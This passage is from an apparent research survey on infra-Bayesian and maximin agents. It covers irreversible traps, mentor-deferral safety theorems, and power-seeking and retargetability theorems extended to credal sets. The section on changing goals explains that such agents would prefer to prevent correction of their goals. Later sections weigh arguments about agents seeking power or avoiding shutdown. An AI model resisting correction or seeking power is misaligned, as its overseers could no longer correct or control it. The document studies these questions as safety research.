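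The problem remains when an agent chooses the best policy under a prior. Matolcsi imagines observations that spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long run of good observations if the agent keeps taking the disadvantageous action until a certain round. The promise is false, and when it fails, a new message replaces it. If the prior gives little weight to any explanation for the Morse code other than a true promise, a Bayes-optimal agent can keep complying for a substantial part of its life. The same can happen to an infra-Bayesian agent, because under its other laws, an adversary with enough control to write messages would have sent bad observations instead. The agent therefore treats the message as strong evidence for the promise.

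A prior that favours simple hypotheses might prevent this, but it might help ordinary Bayesians just as much. Matolcsi cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian predictor that weights computable hypotheses by their simplicity. If every even bit of a sequence is 1, the predictor learns to predict those bits, even when the odd bits follow no computable pattern. This is essentially the "every other bit" example that helped motivate infra-Bayesianism. However, the classical result took a difficult proof, and no computer can run the predictor. It was also unknown whether the result holds when the even bits are random with a fixed bias. An infra-Bayesian agent, by contrast, can represent the regularity as a single law.

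Matolcsi concluded that the general guarantees were "pretty weak", but better than those of classical learning theory. The guarantees would be useful only with a class of laws detailed enough to account for most of the good things that happen to an agent, yet small enough to fit inside the agent. Matolcsi doubted that theorists could say much about which classes are realistic. The regret bounds proved since 2023 show how fast an agent can reach a law's worst-case value, but they don't limit how much reward above that value the agent wastes.

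Kosoy thinks it is natural to assume that a suitable prior exists. Solomonoff induction with limited computing time almost works, and it would be tractable if P = NP, though P ≠ NP is widely believed. Kosoy also takes the success of deep learning across many subjects as a sign that simple algorithms can use very rich priors. This hope is reasonable, but the hardness results of Kosoy and Pathak are less encouraging.

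## Whether maximin keeps an agent away from irreversible harm

A trap is a situation, caused by an irreversible mistake, in which good outcomes are permanently out of reach. Kosoy considers traps central to AI risk, because an attack on the user, corruption of the agent's inputs and a harmful change to its own code can all be traps. A maximin agent plans for the worst case, but how much this protects it from traps depends on which dangers its hypotheses contain and how the designer has grouped them.

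### Why traps defeat regret bounds

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example. An agent gets a reward of 1 in every round as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it gets 0 forever, whatever it does afterwards. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. The agent can't tell which environment it is in before its first choice. If it starts with *a*, it loses nothing in the first environment and 1 per round in the second. If it tosses a coin, it loses 0.5 per round on average in both. No algorithm's average regret can approach zero in both environments, so the class that contains them is not learnable.

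An untried action might lead to high reward forever or to disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk trying it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Infra-Bayesianism has the same problem, because an ordinary environment is a special case of a law. If the two environments are separate laws, the class is still not learnable. If a single law contains both, the lower expectation of every deterministic policy is 0, so the benchmark is 0 too. The agent then has no regret whatever it does, but it may still enter the trap.

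Most regret bounds rule out irreversible harm by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that it returns to the start after each episode. Others compare the agent's performance only with the best it could still achieve after its earlier mistakes. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell performs optimally by this standard, because all its actions are equally bad.

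According to Kosoy, algorithms that achieve low regret in this last sense for sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. That is harmless in a simulator but not in real surgery or spacecraft control, and simulators of those tasks may leave out details that matter.

Average reward is also a poor measure of this kind of risk. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) instead treats each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and takes the product of the payoffs as the objective to maximise. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in every round has an average shortfall of only 0.001, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37.

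### How the grouping of laws affects caution

Infra-Bayesian learners modelled on UCB are pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. Kosoy has warned that this kind of optimism fails badly when there are traps.

Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 per round forever. A new action leads to 0.9 per round forever under one law and 0 forever under another. An optimistic learner tries the new action.

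An agent that maximises the weighted sum of lower expectations may also try the new action. If the second law has weight *w*, the new action is worth (1 − *w*) × 0.9, which exceeds the familiar action's 0.5 whenever *w* is below about 0.44. A Bayesian with the same weights would take the same risk. But if the designer puts both possibilities into a single law, the new action has a lower expectation of 0 and the agent keeps to the familiar one. Maximin therefore adds caution only where one law allows both the good outcome and the bad one.

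A policy chosen by the prior also becomes very hard to compute. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) lists traps among the open problems of a mathematical theory of agents because finding the Bayes-optimal policy is intractable even with a few deterministic hypotheses that each have a few states, and because it is unclear how to define learnability or learning rates at all.

Some priors with traps are still learnable. An agent might start with actions it knows to be safe, use the results to identify more safe actions, and repeat. Kosoy has suggested that in such cases an agent should be optimistic when it can resolve its uncertainty with little loss, and pessimistic when resolving it would involve a large loss. Maximin over a credal set does not make this distinction, because the set does not specify how much the agent would lose by finding out which distribution is true.

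### An agent that respects precedent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed an agent that uses maximin to avoid irreversible mistakes. Like an ordinary Bayesian agent, it has a countable set of world-models (environments, in the terms used so far) and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. At each step, it ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds a threshold β. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the selected models.

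Suppose four models have weights 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. A bold plan is worth 0.9 under the first two and 0.2 under the third, while a cautious plan is worth 0.5 under all of them. With β = 0.9, the agent selects the first three models, whose total weight is 0.95, and prefers the cautious plan. With β = 0.8, it selects only the first two and prefers the bold plan.

In this agent, the weights determine only which models enter the set. A selected model with weight 0.1 can rule out a plan just as one with weight 0.6 can, and a model outside the set has no influence, however bad the outcomes it predicts. In an infra-Bayesian agent, by contrast, the designer fixes which possibilities belong to each law, and the weights determine how much each law's worst case counts.

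A pessimistic agent rarely explores, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, such as a human, who can choose an action when the agent defers. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their current weights. It calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world, and defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. If the mentor's value is 0.8, the agent's is 0.5 and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.15. It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

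Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero, and that in the long run the agent's policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's. The agent can also do better. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, a mentor who chooses by tossing a fair coin averages 0.75, while the pessimistic agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

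### The precedent theorem

The main safety result covers any event *E* that has never happened, whether or not the designers thought of it. For a sufficiently high β, the agent will probably never be the first to cause *E*, so either the mentor causes it first or it never happens.

The proof compares the true environment with a copy in which reward drops to zero forever once *E* happens. Until then, the two make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. The true environment's weight can fall by chance, but the probability that it ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1/100. If β is close enough to 1, the copy therefore probably stays in the selected set as long as *E* has not happened. While the copy is in the set, any action that would cause *E* has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent takes another action with a positive worst-case value,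 or defers to the mentor if there is none.

If *w_E* is the prior weight of the copy, the theorem states that

probability that the agent never causes *E* first ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/*w_E*

Suppose the copy has a prior weight of 0.00001. A 99% guarantee then requires β = 0.9999999, and with β = 0.99999 the guaranteed probability is zero. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while, so that the true environment and its copy both gain weight before the agent takes over.

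The theorem assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models, and that these models include every environment up to some level of computational complexity. A program within that level must be able to recognise *E* from the agent's history and next action. The true rewards must always stay above some positive minimum, so that the agent's worst-case value does not keep returning to zero. To infer that *E* never happens, one must also trust the mentor not to cause it.

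Protection against a catastrophe also discourages the agent from causing other new events, including good ones. The proof applies equally to a first cure for a disease, because the set of models also contains a copy of the world in which reward stops after the cure. The agent can leave such steps to the mentor, but it will probably not take them first if β is high enough to cover them.

There is no bound on how long the agent needs the mentor. The results about performance and deferral hold only in the limit, and Cohen and Hutter note that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments. An agent with β = 0.9999999 might defer for most of its useful life. The agent is also intractable to compute unless its set of models is very simple.

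### How the two theories differ

When Kosoy and Appel presented infra-Bayesianism, Cohen commented that he had been thinking along very similar lines. Kosoy looked at Cohen's paper and replied that the two approaches were very different. Cohen's used pessimism to avoid traps but assumed realizability, whereas infra-Bayesianism dealt with non-realizability and was "to first approximation" a separate matter from traps. Cohen agreed about the results but said the two methods still chose actions in similar ways. Kosoy agreed that both used maximin and that there might be a way to merge them.

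Kosoy's distinction matters for safety claims. If the true environment has zero prior weight, which is the case infra-Bayesianism was designed for, the precedent theorem guarantees nothing. Infra-Bayesian regret bounds permit a partial description of the world but need some assumption that mistakes are recoverable. A shared decision rule is therefore not enough reason to credit infra-Bayesianism with Cohen and Hutter's protection against traps.

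Cohen and Hutter's agent also updates differently, conditioning each model separately and then selecting a new set, without the offsets that keep an infra-Bayesian agent to its plans. More pessimism can make this agent less consistent. In the earlier example with the event E, suppose distributions A and B start with equal weights. After E, B's weight falls to about 0.02. With β = 0.95, the agent drops B and keeps to its plan, but with the more pessimistic β = 0.99, it retains B and reverses the plan.

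### Two experiments with bandits

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on two bandits relevant to caution. In the first, arm 1 succeeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities may change in every round, and an adversary may be choosing them. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so a maximin agent always pulls arm 2, even if arm 1 has long succeeded more often, because past results give no information about the next round.

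The maximin agent pulls arm 2, and its largest possible regret is 0.3 per round, when arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with probability 0.4. An agent that always pulls arm 1 can have a regret of 0.5 per round, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. Each comparison agent had a prior that put all its weight on one corner of the permitted range, and some corners favour arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull arm 2, since the average probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6.

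Like maximin, most other decision rules would choose arm 2 in this problem, because both ends of its range are higher than those of arm 1. If arm 1's range had been 0.3 to 0.9 and arm 2's had been 0.4 to 0.6, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have chosen arm 1, while a maximin agent would have chosen arm 2.

The second problem, the "trap bandit", adds a rare and very large loss. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm pays better but has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky, whereas the Bayesian agents assign a probability to the world being risky.

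| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, probability of risk 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, probability of risk 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, probability of risk 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the action with the highest expected reward. With Thompson sampling, the agent instead draws a hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts on it. This barely helped the misspecified agent, whose catastrophe rate was still 0.645.

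The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the dangerous arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. In that case, the dangerous arm is worth 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3 per pull in a risky world and the other arm is worth 0.3, so each pull of the dangerous arm adds 9.6 to regret. In the median run in mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the dangerous arm once.

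A success makes this agent switch arms. Both arms look the same at first, so it picks one at random. If that arm pays, it is probably the better-paying arm, which in a risky world is the dangerous one. Its worst-case value is then 0.7 × (−9.3) + 0.3 × 0.3 = −6.42, compared with −2.58 for the other arm.

In a safe world, the same reasoning leads the infra-Bayesian agent to the worse arm. Each pull of that arm loses 0.4, so the agent's median regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls in 100 rounds, while the Bayesian's median regret of 0.4 corresponds to one. By being cautious, the infra-Bayesian agent gave up nearly all the reward it could have gained by learning which arm was better.

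### What the trap bandit can show

All the agents, including the misspecified Bayesian, had the risky world among their hypotheses. The misspecified agent's mistake was to give it a weight of 0.01 when 99% of worlds were risky. A very wrong prior is a different problem from non-realizability, so the experiment does not test the main claim made for infra-Bayesianism.

The payoffs determine how wrong the prior must be. An agent that knows which arm pays better gains 0.4 per pull from it in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. Ignoring what the agent might still learn, the arm is worth pulling only if the probability of risk is below 0.04. A Bayesian that gave risky worlds a probability of 0.05 would therefore have avoided the dangerous arm, even though it would still have been badly wrong about how common those worlds were.

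The infra-Bayesian agent was cautious because its designer had pooled the safe and risky worlds into one law without weights. If the designer had made them separate laws with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the agent would have made the same choices as the misspecified Bayesian, because neither law would have contained Knightian uncertainty. The experiment therefore supports treating a suspected danger as Knightian when its probability is unknown and the possible loss is huge, but it does not show that an infra-Bayesian agent will do so by default.

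The problem also lacks a trap in the strict sense, because it is stateless and both arms remain available after a loss of 1,000. The agent can also learn from the loss, whereas in a real trap that information would come too late to help. An agent that pulled the dangerous arm until its first catastrophe would have a catastrophe in 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of runs, which is close to the misspecified Bayesian's rate of 65%.

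Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. At 0.4 per round in a safe world, it would reach about 400 after 1,000 rounds. They also limit their claims to small sets of hypotheses and leave multi-step decisions to future work. The results show that a program can carry out worst-case planning and that this can prevent large losses when the designer has described the danger, but they provide no evidence about dangers the designer left out.

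### Dangers missing from the hypotheses

Suppose a cleaning robot has a single law, under which washing a floor with water succeeds with probability 0.7 and mixing two cleaning products succeeds with a probability between 0.8 and 0.95. In reality, the mixture gives off a poisonous gas, which no distribution in the law includes. The maximin robot mixes the products because the worst-case probability of success is 0.8, compared with 0.7 for water. This guaranteed minimum does not hold because the law is false. A Bayesian robot with the same possibilities would also mix them.

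If the designer widened the law to allow any outcome after any action, the law would be true, but the robot would have no reason to prefer water. To be cautious about an unknown danger, a maximin agent needs a law that is narrow for familiar actions and wide for unfamiliar ones.

For example, the law could allow any outcome after an action that the mentor has never taken, while keeping the probability of 0.7 for water. If the mentor has used only water, the mixture's lower expectation falls to 0 and the robot chooses water. This law can be true even if nobody knows about the gas, and without the complete description of the world that Cohen and Hutter's theorem requires.

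Cohen and Hutter get a similar effect by using a large set of models. For every unprecedented event of limited complexity, the set contains a model that matches the world except that the event ends all reward. The agent therefore represents dangers that its designers never listed, but it relies on the record of past events to tell risky actions from ordinary ones.

A law built on precedent would still not protect an agent automatically. Someone would have to decide when two situations are similar enough for an action to count as familiar. The agent would also weigh this law against the others in its prior. Suppose the law has weight *w*, and the mixture is worth 0 under it and 0.8 under the other laws, while water is worth 0.7 under all of them. The mixture is worth (1 − *w*) × 0.8 overall, so the robot chooses water only if *w* exceeds 0.125. With a smaller weight, it mixes the products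 even though one of its laws allows the disaster.

### Getting the missing information from a mentor

If the agent can't safely learn about a trap by itself, someone else has to supply the information. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, an advisor never enters traps and has at least some small probability of taking the best action. The agent repeatedly samples a hypothesis about the environment and the advisor, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. Before each action, if any hypothesis still under consideration implies that the advisor would never take that action there, the agent lets the advisor choose instead.

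The agent is optimistic about reward but cautious about safety. It won't act alone if even one remaining hypothesis implies that its actions are unsafe, but it can pursue a promising plan when all of them imply that its actions are safe. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, average regret falls as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and the number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If 1 − γ is one in 100 million, these are of order 0.01 and 100, leaving out constants that depend on the hypotheses and the advisor. The true hypothesis must still be one of a finite number that the agent considers, each with finitely many states.

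Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues allow infinitely many states and give the agent no prior knowledge of the environment. The agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and assumes that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones, less reliably the more the states differ. Its average regret relative to the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero, even when some errors are irreversible.

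This approach handles a danger nobody has modelled, such as the poisonous gas, as long as the agent recognises that the situation is new and the mentor knows what to do. Its regret bound is weaker when situations differ in many ways. Over *T* steps, the bound grows as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to measure similarity. Ignoring constants, the bound on average regret per step after a million steps is about 0.03 in one dimension and about 0.53 in ten.

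## Whether maximin makes an agent less retargetable

An agent can pursue its goal cautiously, whatever goal its designer supplies. Worst-case planning would add another kind of safety if it also reduced the share of goals that lead an agent to seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) provides a way to check this by rearranging which outcome gets which value in a utility function and counting how many of the arrangements lead to a given choice. The paper's theorem covers choices among single probability distributions, but the proof also works for credal sets of equal shape.

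### Counting the arrangements

Turner and Tadepalli consider a position in the video game Pac-Man where Pac-Man dies if it goes left. If it goes right, it survives and can end the game at either a cherry or an apple. Suppose its utility function assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, one value to each. There are six ways to do this. These six utility functions form an orbit, which is the set of all versions of a utility function that differ only in which outcome gets which value.

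Death has the highest utility in two of the six versions and one of the fruits has it in the other four, so an agent that maximises utility stays alive in those four. Turner and Tadepalli describe going right as seeking power because it keeps more outcomes within reach. They also measure power more directly, as the average value an optimal agent can get from a position across a wide range of goals. Over these six versions, a dead Pac-Man gets 5 on average, while a living one gets 10 in four versions and 5 in two, or about 8.3 on average.

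To generalise this, let *A* be the smaller set of outcomes and *B* the larger one. Let *p*(*X* | θ) be the probability that the agent chooses something in the set *X* when its parameter, usually a utility function, is θ. A decision rule is simply retargetable from *A* to *B* if there is a single permutation φ such that, for every θ,

if *p*(*A* | θ) > *p*(*B* | θ), then *p*(*B* | φθ) > *p*(*A* | φθ)

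For Pac-Man, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry pairs each version that favours death with a different version that favours fruit, so at least as many versions favour fruit as favour death.

A rule is *n*-fold retargetable if *n* permutations each move the choice from *A* to *B* and no two of them produce the same version. If *k* versions favour *A*, each permutation turns them into *k* versions that favour *B*. These sets don't overlap, so at least *nk* versions favour *B*. For Pac-Man, *n* is 2, because swapping death with the cherry turns the two versions that favour death into the two that favour the cherry, and swapping death with the apple turns them into the two that favour the apple. If going right led to 500 different fruits, at most one version in 501 would favour death.

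*B* must contain copies of *A*, meaning that swapping some pairs of outcomes turns the options in *A* into options in *B*. Having more options than *A* isn't enough. Suppose going left leads to outcome 1 for certain, and going right offers two gambles between outcomes 2 and 3, one with odds of 30 to 70 and the other 70 to 30. No swap turns a certain outcome into a gamble. If the outcomes have utilities 10, 9 and 0 in some order, the gambles are worth at most 7 when outcome 1 has utility 9, and at most 6.3 when it has utility 10. The agent therefore goes left in four of the six possible orders, although there are more options on the right.

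### Agents that do not maximise

The theorem does not depend on the agent choosing the best outcome. The table gives the probability that Pac-Man survives under several decision rules. Each column covers two of the six versions.

| Decision rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise utility | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimise utility | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Satisfice: pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
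| Pick any outcome at random | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Always pick death | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A utility minimiser survives in as many versions as a maximiser. The satisficer is more likely to survive than to die in two versions and equally likely to do either in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same *n*-fold tendency for any rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options.

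They also cover the quantilizer, which ranks the options by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. Their result for quantilizers assumes that every option has the same probability before the ranking. Suppose instead that death starts with a probability of 0.98, each fruit starts with 0.01, and *q* is 0.5. Even when death is the worst outcome, both fruits together make up only 0.02 of the 0.5 probability in the top half, so the agent still picks death with probability 0.96. Rearranging the utilities has almost no effect because it doesn't change the starting probabilities.

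Turner and Tadepalli call the rule that always picks death "stubborn". It ignores its parameter, so no permutation can move its choice to a fruit. An agent that picks at random also ignores its parameter, but it counts as retargetable from death to fruit because the definition only restricts what happens at parameter values where the agent favours death, and the random agent never does. The same is true of an agent that always picks the cherry. So a rule can be retargetable in this technical sense even if nobody can influence what it does.

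An agent may also be hard to retarget because it is incompetent. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the deep learning algorithm DQN cannot learn to leave the first room, so changing its reward function cannot make it go elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli contrast it with an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and is rewarded for the items it has collected. If that algorithm stays in the first room because a key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere, swapping their values makes it leave. They expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable for this reason. A designer who wants a useful agent therefore cannot rely on it being hard to retarget.

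### From lotteries to credal sets

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem does not quite apply to maximin agents. They describe each option by a lottery, a single probability distribution over outcomes, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent may describe it by a credal set. No published proof seems to cover this case, but their lemmas are enough to construct one.

With *d* possible outcomes, a lottery *x* is a list of *d* probabilities and a utility function *u* is a list of *d* utilities. The expected utility *x*·*u* is the sum of each probability times the corresponding utility. Applying the same permutation φ to both lists only reorders the terms of this sum, so (φ*x*)·(φ*u*) = *x*·*u*.

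Now let an option be a credal set *K* of lotteries. Its value to a maximin agent is its lower expectation:

*v*(*K*, *u*) = minimum, over all *x* in *K*, of *x*·*u*

Let φ*K* be the credal set that results from rearranging every lottery in *K*. Then

*v*(φ*K*, φ*u*) = minimum, over all *x* in *K*, of (φ*x*)·(φ*u*) = *v*(*K*, *u*)

Rearranging the credal set and the utilities together therefore leaves the option's value unchanged. Turner and Tadepalli prove the corresponding property for functions of expected utilities, which include the minimum.

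The counting argument needs only this property. Suppose the agent must choose an option from *A* or *B*, where each option is a credal set. Suppose also that there are *n* permutations φ_1, …, φ_*n*, where each φ_*i* swaps some pairs of outcomes, maps *A* to a copy *B_i* inside *B*, and leaves the other copies unchanged. Let *V*(*A*, *u*) be the value of the best option in *A* under *u*. Suppose the agent prefers *A* under *u*, so that *V*(*A*, *u*) > *V*(*B*, *u*).

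After the permutation φ_*i*, the copy *B_i* has the value that *A* had before, and *A* has the value that *B_i* had before:

*V*(*B_i*, φ_*i* *u*) = *V*(*A*, *u*) > *V*(*B*, *u*) ≥ *V*(*B_i*, *u*) = *V*(*A*, φ_*i* *u*)

The agent therefore prefers *B* under φ_*i* *u*.

It remains to show that different permutations never produce the same utility function. Suppose they did, so that φ_*i* *u* = φ_*j* *u*′, where the agent prefers *A* under both *u* and *u*′. Under this function, *B_j* has the value *V*(*A*, *u*′). But φ_*i* leaves *B_j* unchanged, so *B_j* also has the value *V*(*B_j*, *u*), which is less than *V*(*A*, *u*), and therefore *V*(*A*, *u*′) < *V*(*A*, *u*). Exchanging the roles of *i* and *j* gives the opposite inequality, which is a contradiction. The number of versions of the utility function under which the agent prefers *B* is therefore at least *n* times the number under which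 it prefers *A*, as for an expected-utility maximiser.

For example, suppose a robot can go to one of three places, one through a left door and two through a right door. The places have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. On a careful trip, the robot reaches its intended place with probability 0.7. On a bold trip, that probability can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. If the robot misses, it is equally likely to end up at either of the other two places.

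| Utility of the intended place | Careful trip | Bold trip, worst case | Bold trip, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.75 | 6.25 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 2.25 | 0 | 3.75 |

A maximin robot and a robot that plans for the best case both go to the place worth 10, the first cautiously and the second boldly. Both go through the right-hand door in four of the six versions, so maximin changes how the robot travels but not how many goals lead it to go right.

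Extreme ignorance is an exception, but it also makes the agent useless. If every option's credal set contains all possible lotteries, the agent is indifferent between its options under every utility function, so its designer can't direct it toward any goal, harmful or not.

### Best cases, priors and updates

The proof uses no property specific to the worst case. The same result holds for best-case planning, which replaces the minimum with a maximum, and for Hurwicz's mixtures of the minimum and maximum.

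The result also holds for an agent with a prior over several laws, provided the same permutation copies the option under every law, because then no term in the weighted sum of lower expectations changes. A lemma by Turner and Tadepalli shows that a weighted average of rules with this symmetry has it too. If options on one side are more uncertain than their counterparts on the other, the count may differ.

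Updating does not remove the symmetry either. If the outcomes are complete histories, swapping the utilities of two histories that are still possible does not change an infra-Bayesian agent's offsets, because these come entirely from histories that the observation has ruled out. The same proof therefore applies to the remaining choices, as long as matching options have the same scales and offsets. The scales and offsets may differ when payoffs depend on a prediction, as in counterfactual mugging.

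### Choosing a goal, changing it and seeking power

The word "retargetable" suggests that a designer can choose the agent's goal. Maximin does not prevent this, since infra-Bayesian learners pursue whatever reward function the designer supplies. The designer can also use this ability for safety. For example, to make Pac-Man accept death, the designer could give death a utility of 10, and a maximiser would go left.

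Whether a running agent will let people change its goal is a separate question. The agent judges a proposed change by its current utility function. Suppose that keeping its present goal guarantees it a utility of 0.8, while accepting a new goal would give it between 0.1 and 0.6. A maximin agent, a Bayesian and a best-case planner will all prefer to prevent the change, since even 0.6 is less than 0.8. The orbit theorem does not cover this situation because it compares agents that have different goals from the start. An agent may therefore be easy to direct before anyone switches it on and still resist correction afterwards.

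Whether an agent tends to seek power depends on its available options as well as its decision rule. If going left and going right each led to two fruits, a designer could direct a utility maximiser to any of the four, but neither left nor right would have an advantage across the orbit. Evidence that a maximin agent is easy to direct is therefore not evidence that it will seek power. An agent that nobody can direct may also end up with power. In the original problem, the agent that picks at random survives two times in three, although no designer can influence its choice.

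### What the count says about a real agent

The result concerns a set of goals, but a real agent has only one of them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that retargetability extends the theorem to more decision rules, but that "tends to" still refers to orbits of objectives, not to any fixed agent.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, interprets claims about "most" utility functions in two ways. If such a claim is about a particular agent, it is irrelevant to what that agent does, because the agent acts on its own utility function and not on rearrangements of it. If the claim is about agents that designers could easily have built instead, it assumes designers have little control over which goal an agent acquires, and Thorstad argues that this assumption needs separate support.

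Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the point with someone who could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make robbery the better choice, but this hardly shows that the person could easily have become a robber. If the person could also commit blackmail (−150) or murder (−500), a crime would have the highest value in 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, but the person would not be much more likely to commit one.

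Turner and Tadepalli suggest that the count could apply to real systems. They think different reward functions would train different internal goals into a capable agent, so most reward functions would produce agents that seek power. They call this speculation and add that their results do not prove that anyone will build such an agent. Even if they are right about training, people tend to write simple reward functions rather than choose them at random from an orbit, and most rearrangements of a simple function are not simple. The count is more informative when designers have little idea which goal their training has produced.

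Thorstad's "Dreamland" example raises a different problem. In the original theorem by Turner and colleagues, which covers only optimal policies, shutdown is a single state, and most reward functions favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces that state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

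In the Pac-Man problem, for example, one could add seven harmless dreams to the three existing outcomes (death, the cherry and the apple). If all ten outcomes have different utilities, a dream is the best outcome in 70% of the arrangements. By the counting argument, designers could then make most agents harmless by offering them enough dreams. Thorstad sympathises with the reply that a sensible agent would give such similar dreams similar utilities, but notes that this reply abandons the counting argument. If the number of dream states does not matter, it should not matter much that shutdown is only one state. The count therefore depends on how the modeller divides the world into outcomes, and maximin does not help with that choice.

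Keeping options open is also very different from taking power over people. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophic risk needs agents that want power badly enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money is useful for many goals, but most people who want it would not rob a bank. An agent could also seek power in the theorem's sense because it wants to be in the best position to help humanity or save the whales. Turner and Tadepalli accept that a tendency to stay active can be harmless. For instance, people would want a well-aligned robotic cartographer to prevent its own deactivation.

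Thorstad also expects capable systems to recognise moral reasons that a simple reward function leaves out. When asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research into a cure for cancer, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused and explained why this would be wrong. This is evidence of moral understanding, but weaker evidence of how a system would act if it had the power to carry out such a plan.

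These criticisms apply equally to the version for credal sets, so it does not show that an infra-Bayesian agent would seek power. It does show that using maximin does not by itself make an agent safer. If every option has a counterpart with equal uncertainty, the rule does not reduce the share of goals that favour the larger set. An argument that maximin discourages power-seeking therefore has to rely on something else, such as the agent's particular goal or a difference in how uncertain its options are.

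### When the goal is unknown

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the claim that Thorstad criticises. Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. Every rearrangement of the utilities is equally likely, any utility function is possible, and the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others. One position gives the agent more power than another if it offers a wider range of lotteries.

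Suppose one position offers every lottery that a second does, plus at least one that the second can't match even by randomising. The random agent is then more likely to choose the first. Staying alive roughly meets this condition, since a living agent can usually do nothing and get what it would have got by dying. But if the lotteries match only after the outcomes are permuted, as with Turner and Tadepalli's copies, Tarsney proves only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more options.

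For example, suppose that going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down offers a copy of that lottery plus one more. Yet the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, so it is equally likely to do either.

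Which of two positions gives an agent more power sometimes depends on the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is satisfied with nine of the ten outcomes prefers the first position, because eliminating the bad outcome raises its chance of satisfaction to 1, compared with about 0.92 in the second. An agent that is satisfied with only one outcome prefers the second position, where its chance is 0.25 instead of about 0.11.

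Tarsney concludes that power is useful for many goals, but that this may not predict much when seeking power is risky and requires giving up other desirable things. The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every goal makes such power attractive, unless the agent's alternatives are already very good or the drawbacks are severe. Tarsney also points out that an imprecise prediction can still matter, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be worrying. These arguments do not show that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random, and Tarsney does not claim that they do.

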